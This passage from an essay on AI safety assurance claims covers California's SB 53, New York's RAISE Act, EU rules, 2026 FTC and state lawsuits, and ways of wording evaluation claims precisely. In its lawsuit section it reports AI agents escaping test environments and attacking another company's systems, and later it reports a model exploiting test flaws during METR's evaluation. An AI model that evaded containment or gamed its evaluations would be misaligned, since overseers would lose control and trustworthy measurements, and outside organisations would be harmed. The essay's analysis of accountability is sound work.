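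New York's RAISE Act will add similar rules on 1 January 2027. The version first passed went further. Americans for Responsible Innovation, which campaigns for AI regulation, praised that version in *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) for requiring reasonable safeguards and barring companies from releasing models that pose unreasonable catastrophic risks. Under that version, a company with a weak framework could have broken the law even while following its framework.

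The governor then negotiated changes and signed the amended version on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The new text, in the New York State Assembly's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), replaces the original requirements with rules close to California's. It bans the same false statements and has the same exception for good faith. It requires slightly more detail, since companies must describe "in detail" how they "handle" each subject. They must also report serious incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California.

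New York also cut the penalties. A summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster, *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*, puts the new maximum at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, a tenth of the original amounts. California legislators had already reduced SB 53's maximum from $10 million to $1 million and added the good-faith exception, according to a California State Assembly analysis. A $1 million penalty is 0.2% of a year's revenue for a company that only just qualifies as large.

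Only New York's attorney general can sue under the RAISE Act, so a buyer who relied on a false statement would have to sue under another law. The act prohibits smaller frontier developers from making false statements about catastrophic risk, but its penalties apply only to large developers.

Both states therefore hold companies to their own statements. A buyer can now give somewhat more weight to a large developer's statement that it follows its framework, because lying about it is illegal. The buyer still has to read the framework to find out whether following it would make a model safe.

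### Marks and codes in the European Union

European consumer law bans some assurance claims outright. The Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, adopted in 2005, has an annex of practices that are always unfair, so a regulator doesn't have to show that they would mislead the average consumer. Four of them concern assurance. A business may not:

- claim to have signed a code of conduct when it has not
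- display a trust mark or quality mark without the necessary authorisation
- claim that a public or other body has endorsed a code of conduct when it has not
- claim that a public or private body has approved, endorsed or authorised the business or its product when this is untrue, or when the business is not meeting the terms of the approval.

The last of these would cover "approved by NIST", as well as a vendor that kept advertising a certificate after the certifier had suspended it. But the list deals with false claims to have a mark. A company that displays a genuine mark in a misleading way falls under the directive's general rules, which work much like the American test. The directive also protects only consumers, so a company that buys AI software has to rely on separate, less detailed rules on misleading advertising.

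Under the directive, a business that says it is bound by a code of conduct and then breaks it may be acting unlawfully, but only if the commitment is firm and verifiable rather than aspirational. "We will publish a safety report every six months" would probably qualify, but "we aim to lead the industry in responsible AI" would not.

Since September 2026, the EU has required companies that advertise their future environmental performance to have clear, public and verifiable commitments, a detailed plan for meeting them, and regular checks by an independent expert. There is no equivalent rule for promises about AI safety, so these requirements apply to an airline that advertises a plan to be carbon neutral by 2040 but not to an AI company that advertises a plan to keep its models under control.

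The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025, is the code that AI companies mention most often in Europe. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter applies only to the most capable models, which the AI Act treats as posing systemic risk. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed the whole code. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused to sign.

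Signing the code involves more than most vendors mean by "committed". The company chooses the code as its way of showing that it meets the Act's rules for general-purpose models. For the most capable models, it also takes on fairly specific duties, such as writing a safety framework, reporting on its models to the EU's AI Office and, with some exceptions, bringing in independent evaluators.

Nobody checks a company's models before it signs the code. Under the code's own terms, following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance with the Act. The Commission also announced that, during the first year, it would treat signatories that had not yet implemented everything as acting in good faith. A company could therefore truthfully call itself a signatory in late 2025 while still some way from meeting its commitments under the code. Meta, which did not sign, must still obey the Act but may do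 so by other means. A company can truthfully say "we have signed the EU code" even when "we comply with the EU AI Act" would be false.

### The investigations and lawsuits of 2026

The earlier cases mostly involved small companies and single products. In the autumn of 2026, American regulators turned to the largest AI developers, after several of them disclosed that their AI agents had escaped from test environments and attacked other organisations' computers. No court has yet ruled on any of the accusations that followed.

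The FTC confirmed on 30 September that it was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies. It had opened the inquiry in the summer, according to CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks*. The confirmation came one day after technology leaders signed a self-regulation accord at the White House (Ruberry, 2026, *US watchdog to investigate AI labs for potential consumer harms*). Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI had commented in the first reports, according to the summary in Bot Mutiny's *FTC Confirms Probe of OpenAI, Anthropic Over Consumer Risks* (2026). The FTC also planned to ask METR, whose assessments both companies have used, for information.

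On 14 October, the FTC sent OpenAI and Anthropic formal demands for documents. Curi (2026), in *FTC subpoenas OpenAI, Anthropic over consumer harms*, reported that each demand ran to more than 50 pages and covered security incidents, safeguards and marketing materials. The details come from one unnamed source, who also said the FTC intends to make senior executives testify. The request for marketing materials suggests that the agency wants to compare what the companies told the public with what they knew. Deception cases centre on that comparison, but the FTC has not accused either company of anything.

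The attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI in their own state's courts on the same day. They allege that OpenAI misled consumers about how safe ChatGPT is and failed to disclose risks it knew about. According to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026), they also allege that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to be too agreeable, and that the chatbot can reinforce delusions, give dangerous medical advice and encourage self-harm. The states want penalties, damages and changes to the product. Some also want limits on AI that improves itself, unless OpenAI can show that the AI is aligned with human values.

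These cases depend heavily on what people understood by "safe". Iowa's attorney general, Brenna Bird, told reporters that "OpenAI claims ChatGPT is safe" while it harms people. A parent could take such a claim to mean that the chatbot will not harm a child, or only that OpenAI has taken sensible precautions. The states will need to show which statements OpenAI made and how reasonable people read them.

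*Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) quotes OpenAI's reply that it had built "industry-leading age-specific protections" that many other AI products lack, and that no system can be perfect. Saying that no system can be perfect is a fair qualification, and it would have helped if OpenAI had put it next to its earlier safety claims. The statement about "industry-leading" protections is a new assurance claim. A court might dismiss "industry-leading" as puffery, but a parent may reasonably expect that somebody has compared the products.

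California's lawsuit against OpenAI, filed on 16 November, is more directly about assurance. Attorney General Rob Bonta's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI repeatedly made misleading claims to users and the public that it monitored its models robustly and tested them in secure environments. In July, hundreds of OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, for about two and a half days. The state alleges that OpenAI missed or ignored signs of the escape in the weeks beforehand, and learned of the attack only when Hugging Face reported it. It also alleges that OpenAI broke its own internal policies, and says the company has admitted losing control of agents more than 80 times during testing.

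If California proves these facts, OpenAI's assurances will be hard to defend. "Robust monitoring" is vague, but a reasonable reader would expect it to catch hundreds of agents attacking another company for two days. OpenAI could answer that it had monitoring and secure environments but they failed, which happens to careful companies too. Much will depend on OpenAI's exact words and what its staff knew at the time.

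The title page of California's complaint against OpenAI cites the state's Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance law, but not SB 53. The older laws give the state some advantages. SB 53's ban covers only statements about catastrophic risk and frameworks, and it exempts those that were reasonable and made in good faith. Under the Unfair Competition Law, the state has to show only that the public was likely to be deceived, whatever the company intended. *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures* (Katz, 2026) reports that California wants financial penalties and court-ordered changes to OpenAI's practices.

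OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, responded that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a challenge that every major AI laboratory has identified. He also said that the company takes misalignment seriously and will keep working with the attorney general's office (Barmann, 2026, *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*). That other laboratories face the same challenge may be a good argument against treating OpenAI worse than its rivals. It is a weaker answer to the charge of deception, because a company that knew its agents were hard to contain had more reason to be careful about calling its containment secure.

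### Whether liability makes companies say less

A company can reduce its legal risk by improving its products, gathering better evidence or writing vaguer claims, and writing vaguer claims costs the least. IntelliVision got into trouble for claiming "zero gender or racial bias" but would have been safe saying "we care about fairness", which gives buyers no information. SB 53 may encourage the same caution. A developer that promises monthly tests risks a fine whenever it misses a month, but it faces little risk if it promises only to test "as appropriate".

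Companies may also say less about danger. A commenter on the LessWrong post *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* argued that the ban on misleading statements gives companies a reason to avoid talking about catastrophic risk, even in interviews. The good-faith exception should protect an executive who gives an honest and reasonable estimate, but a cautious lawyer may still advise saying nothing rather than relying on that defence.

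CBS News' *Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI developers can't control their own tech* reports that four nonprofit groups sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business on 12 November 2026 to try to block their development of AI models. In Platkin LLP's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law*, the groups use the companies' own warnings to argue that they know how dangerous their technology is. They quote Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who estimated a roughly 25% chance that things go "really, really badly", and a passage in Anthropic's share filing about catastrophic harm. If the suit succeeds, the companies' frankness about risk will have helped the groups block their work.

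Some evidence from finance suggests that companies disclose more when they face less legal risk. In 1995, Congress gave companies more protection from lawsuits over inaccurate forecasts, provided that they include meaningful warnings. Johnson, Kasznik and Nelson (2001) studied high-technology firms before and after the change and found that more of them issued forecasts afterwards, without an obvious fall in quality. The risk of lawsuits had apparently been keeping firms from sharing useful information. But earnings forecasts are easier to check than claims about AI safety, because companies report their actual earnings within a few months.

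Buyers may lose little when a company withdraws a claim it could not support. If nobody can show that Pieces' advertised rate of one severe error in 100,000 is right, a hospital is no worse off when the company stops advertising it. The settlements with IntelliVision and Pieces still allow the companies to make precise claims if they have or explain the evidence.

Large developers also cannot stay silent. SB 53 requires them to produce a framework covering ten subjects and a report with every new frontier model, and the California Legislature cited uneven voluntary reporting as a reason for passing it. Securities law encourages companies to say more about risks, which partly explains the length of the warnings in Anthropic's share filing. Under the FTC's standard, a company can be liable if it mentions successful tests but omits a serious failure.

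The effect of liability therefore probably depends on the kind of statement. Liability is most likely to help with factual claims about products, because the company holds the evidence and can check it before making the claim. It is more likely to do harm with voluntary promises and warnings, because no law requires them and the company can avoid the risk by leaving them out. The good-faith exception protects honest warnings, but it does not protect a company that breaks a demanding promise in its own framework, even for good reasons.

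It is too early to tell how AI companies have responded. Anthropic replaced its main safety promise less than two months after SB 53 took effect, but it gave other reasons for the change, and the promise was in its voluntary policy rather than its compliance framework. A researcher could compare the frameworks companies published before January 2026 with the later versions and count how many times "will" became "aim to".

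## Wording that brings belief closer to the evidence

A company that fears lawsuits can replace "will" with "aim to", or it can keep making firm claims and state exactly what supports them. Standard setters and researchers have proposed several ways to encourage exact claims, but few have tested whether these give readers more accurate beliefs. The main tests are experiments on adding explanations to audit reports, and their results are disappointing.

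### Fixed phrases

The Global Reporting Initiative (GRI) publishes standards for reporting on a company's effects on the economy, the environment and people. Like NIST's framework, the standards set no threshold for good or bad performance, but GRI (2021) controls how companies may describe their use of them.

A company may write that it has reported "in accordance with" the GRI standards only if it meets nine requirements. Among other things, it must work out where its impacts are greatest, report on each of those topics, and explain anything it leaves out. A company that can't meet all nine may write "with reference to" instead, which only requires it to publish an index of what it reported, include a statement worded by GRI, and notify GRI.

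These statements specify several things that "aligned with" leaves out. Both include the company's name and the first and last days of the reporting period. The weaker statement also specifies its scope, which is only the information listed in the index. The index names the edition of the main standard and shows where to find each item.

GRI accepts only four reasons for leaving something out: the item does not apply, the law forbids disclosure, the information is confidential, or it is unavailable or incomplete. A company that cites confidentiality must describe the constraint. Companies must always report seven items, including the reporting period and their practice on external assurance.

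GRI used to present the two phrases side by side, but changed this to make clear that it prefers "in accordance with". GRI's *Annual Report 2021* uses the weaker phrase for its own reporting and discloses that GRI sought no external assurance. The revised standards were not yet in force, but the report is still a good example of an organisation claiming no more than it had done.

NIST, or a group of large buyers, could adopt similar rules for NIST's framework. In the imaginary example described earlier, Company A, with 24 of the 72 outcomes, would have to write "with reference to" and list those 24. Company B, with 68, could use the stronger phrase if it explained the four it left out. The rules would need to specify which outcomes no company may omit. Otherwise, Company B could leave out safety and still use the stronger phrase.

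The rules could not copy GRI's exactly, because GRI's phrases are about disclosure. A company with no human rights policy can satisfy GRI by reporting that it has none. If the same rule applied to NIST's framework, Company A could claim to be "in accordance with" it by admitting that it tests nothing. That admission would appear in the index, but people who saw only the phrase would be badly misled.

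GRI also doesn't require anyone outside the company to check the claim. Readers may not notice the difference between the phrases, just as they often miss the difference between limited and reasonable assurance. Fixed phrases therefore mostly help readers who know the rules or open the index.

A company can also define its terms. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) defines an evaluation as a specific test or measurement, and an assessment as a broader judgement about whether evidence supports a claim. OpenAI had earlier used both words for the same outside tests of GPT-5. The distinction would help readers if other companies adopted it, but a glossary in a blog post doesn't require anyone to.

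### Standard disclosures

Another approach is to require the same kinds of information with every result, without changing the verbs. Staufer, Reuel and colleagues (2025), in *Audit Cards*, reviewed 25 papers on AI evaluation and drew up a list of what a report should disclose. The list covers six kinds of information, and for each one evaluators should justify their choices and state their assumptions and limitations. The researchers then scored 20 evaluation reports on frontier models, giving 0 for no information, 1 for minimal and 2 for comprehensive.

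| Information | What the report should disclose | Average score (out of 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Who | The evaluators' expertise and background | 0.75 |
| What | The version tested, the scope, the goal, and what would make the findings obsolete | 1.25 |
| How | The method, and how to interpret the scores | 1.15 |
| Access and resources | What the evaluators could see, and their time, computing power and funding | 0.35 |
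| Integrity | How the company chose and paid them, and any conflicts of interest | 0.15 |
| Review and communication | Who reviewed the work, and how to report errors | 1.10 |

Most reports described the test reasonably well but left out the terms on which the evaluators worked. Only seven disclosed anything about access or resources. Three disclosed something about selection, pay or conflicts of interest, but those disclosures were mostly about the people hired to provide human comparison scores. None stated what would make its findings obsolete.

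The scores measure disclosure, not the quality of the work, so a report that explained why nobody had reviewed it could get full marks for review. All 20 reports date from 2025 or earlier. METR's November 2026 report on Anthropic would probably have scored much higher, because it disclosed the terms of the work.

Staufer and colleagues also interviewed ten experts but excluded two off-the-record interviews from the analysis. According to the other eight, people in the field judge evaluators informally, by reputation and past work. Companies' release schedules often leave evaluators short of time, and several interviewees wanted guidance on how long an evaluation should take. Policymakers also have little time and read the reports at a high level, so the main readers are other evaluators. A longer report might do little for the people who most need help understanding it.

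Buyers can still turn the list into questions. Which version did the evaluators examine, and what did the company exclude? Did the evaluators have more access than an ordinary customer? What did the contract stop them from publishing?

OpenAI also wants reports to include the budget for each test and the checks that the result is valid. Both can change a conclusion. In one UK government test of hacking ability, giving models ten times as much text to work with improved their performance by up to 59%. METR first estimated that GPT-5.4 could handle tasks that take a person about 13 hours. The estimate fell to about six hours after METR disallowed runs in which the model had exploited flaws in the test.

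Checklists like this have a poor record because filling them in takes time and often repeats work done for other documents. Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) therefore built software, described in *Evaluation Cards*, that automatically collects published results and shows readers what is missing. The software covers about 102,000 results for 5,816 models. At least one setting needed to rerun the test was missing for 96.5% of the combinations of model, test and measure. Where a developer and an outsider had both reported on the same model and test, the outsiders supplied 16.6% of the basic settings and the developers supplied none.

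The typical test had documentation for the equivalent of three out of 28 fields. This figure is low partly because the software draws on a database that had documentation cards for only a third of the tests.

Reuel and colleagues display each documentation gap in two ways. A researcher sees the names of the missing settings, while a policymaker reads "How this model was prompted during testing is not documented." People who tried the system liked it, but nobody has yet tested whether it changes what they believe about a model.

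### Findings that expire

*Frontier AI Auditing* proposes "live certification" to make findings lapse when their assumptions fail. Each certificate would specify conditions such as the model version, the safety settings and how customers access the system, and define which changes are big enough to require a new check. The company would warn the auditor of planned changes, and after a big change the certificate would lapse or drop to a lower status until the auditor had reviewed the change.

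How often auditors check something would depend on how fast it changes. They might examine a company's governance once or twice a year, do extra reviews after a major release or serious incident, and monitor the model's day-to-day behaviour automatically.

A yearly check may not be enough. Suppose a vendor updates its chatbot every month, and each update has a 5% chance of changing the behaviour that the auditor tested. After a year, the chance that none of the 12 updates has changed that behaviour is 54% (0.95^12).

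Some industries already work this way. In aviation, an organisation whose changes take it outside the terms of its approval has to apply for an amendment. But AI vendors update their products far more often, and Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has agreed how big a change should trigger a new check. If the trigger is too sensitive, certificates will lapse every few weeks and buyers will start to ignore them, while a trigger that is too lax makes the expiry condition useless. The vendor will also usually be the first to know about a change, and it has a commercial reason to call it minor.

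### Longer explanations

The auditing profession has tried to correct readers' beliefs by explaining more in the audit report. The international standard ISA 700 requires the report to state the responsibilities of the auditor and the company's management. *The ISA 700 Auditor's Report and the Audit Expectation Gap* (Gold, Gronewold and Pott, 2012) tested whether this helps. German auditors and users of accounts read a summary of a company's accounts, along with an auditor's report that contained either the full explanations or only the opinion.

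Auditors and users largely agreed about management's responsibilities and how reliable the accounts were. But they disagreed about the auditor's responsibilities, and the explanations did not narrow that gap. An earlier conference paper by Gold and colleagues describes an experiment of the same design in Germany and the Netherlands, with financial analysts and students as the users.

Accountants later added a section on key audit matters, the issues that mattered most in that audit. Coram and Wang (2020), in *The effect of disclosing key audit matters and accounting standard precision*, tested the section on nonprofessional readers and found that it had no effect on the gap by itself, so text about the specific company did no better than standard text.

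One possible reason is that, as Dennis argued, some readers understand auditors' duties but disagree with them, so an explanation won't change their minds. Readers may also skip paragraphs that look nearly the same in every report.

Added text can help readers judge how strong the evidence is. Low and Boo's readers could tell two levels of assurance apart once the report compared them, and a short note about cholesterol drugs led more people to choose the drug with better evidence. Both texts compared the evidence in front of readers with stronger or weaker evidence, whereas the ISA 700 paragraphs mainly describe who is responsible for what. The idea that such comparisons help is only a promising guess, because it rests on a handful of experiments on different subjects. If it is right, an AI evaluator could help readers more with one sentence than with a page of definitions, such as "We tested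 the model through its public interface for three weeks; a fuller audit would also have examined its training records."

### Three claims, rewritten

Suppose an invented vendor, Larkfield, sells banks a customer-service chatbot called Teller. Its website makes three claims, each of which leaves out most of the six parts of a full claim. The first is "Our AI governance is aligned with NIST's framework." Larkfield could write this instead:

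> In June 2026, our compliance staff compared how we build and monitor Teller with version 1.0 of the NIST AI Risk Management Framework. We found records showing that we achieve 51 of its 72 outcomes. We do not yet achieve the other 21, which include testing for bias. The comparison leaves out our other products, and nobody outside the company has checked it.

A bank could ask for the full list of outcomes with the matching record named beside each, then ask to see a few of those records. If Larkfield has counted its plan for handling incidents, for example, the bank could ask for notes from the last drill.

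Larkfield also claims that "Independent experts have audited Teller." Here the rewrite needs a different verb:

> In September 2026, Hollis Bray, a testing firm we paid, tested version 4.2 of Teller against our rule that it must never reveal one customer's account details to another. Over two weeks, the firm tried 3,000 times to make Teller break the rule, using only the customer interface, and never succeeded. Hollis Bray did not test the quality of Teller's answers or examine the underlying model. This result no longer applies if we change the model, its filters or its access to accounts.

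By the arithmetic in *R-BED*, 3,000 attempts without a failure are enough to be 95% confident that the failure rate is no higher than one in 1,000. This holds only for the kinds of attempt Hollis Bray made, and only if the attempts were independent. The bank should therefore ask how varied the attempts were and which version of Teller it would receive. It should also get the signed report directly from Hollis Bray. Even with good answers, this work would rank near the bottom of the AI Assurance Levels.

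The last claim is "We are committed to keeping Teller safe." Larkfield can't show that it has kept this promise, and nobody else can show that it hasn't. A promise that outsiders can check would have to be much narrower:

> Until the end of 2027, we will test Teller every month with 500 questions about debt. If more than five answers break our published rules on harmful advice, we will switch off debt advice for all customers within two working days. Our head of risk marks the answers, and no outsider checks the marking. We can change this promise only after giving customers 90 days' notice.

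The bank could ask for the results so far and find out what Larkfield did after any month with more than five bad answers. It could also mark a sample of the answers itself. It may decide that five in 500 is too many, which it could not have discussed with Larkfield from the original sentence. The bank should put the wording in the contract if the promise matters to it.

### What precise wording costs

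The original claims total 20 words and the rewrites 211. Many people will not read the longer versions, and most people in the window experiment could not recall the added box and its figure. Larkfield should therefore put the main limits in the short version too, for example: "Outside testers found no leaks of account details in Teller 4.2 (two weeks, September 2026)." Fuller reporting also takes evaluators' time, and Staufer and colleagues warn that it may be hard for small organisations.

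Some details should stay secret. If Hollis Bray published its attack methods, criminals could try them on other chatbots. The Canadian AI Safety Institute's *What information should AI evaluators share?* recommends as much transparency as possible by default. In a summary of that paper, UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, lists data on chemical and biological hazards among the details evaluators may withhold. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a proposed standard for reporting tests of those hazards, lets a third party attest to details that would be unsafe to publish. *Frontier AI Auditing* suggests that a company publish a summary of the full audit report, with the auditor's attestation that the summary is fair. That could prevent cases like HireVue's, but readers would still have to trust the auditor, as they do with METR's redacted evidence.

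The most serious drawback of exact wording may be lost sales. Larkfield now admits that it misses 21 outcomes and that nobody outside has checked its comparison, while a rival with a worse record can still write "aligned". Pfeuffer's study of labels suggests that buyers may assume the best about a vendor that says little. In one of de Almeida and colleagues' experiments, a certification label raised trust slightly more when it listed its requirements, which suggests that detail can be attractive, but that list contained no bad news. Nobody appears to have tested an exact claim that states its limits against a rival's vague one.

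If exact claims lose sales, few vendors will make them unless their competitors do too. Large buyers could remove the disadvantage by asking every bidder for the number of outcomes achieved, the name of the checker, the version tested and the date. The rival would then have to give its own number, and Larkfield's 51 might be the highest.
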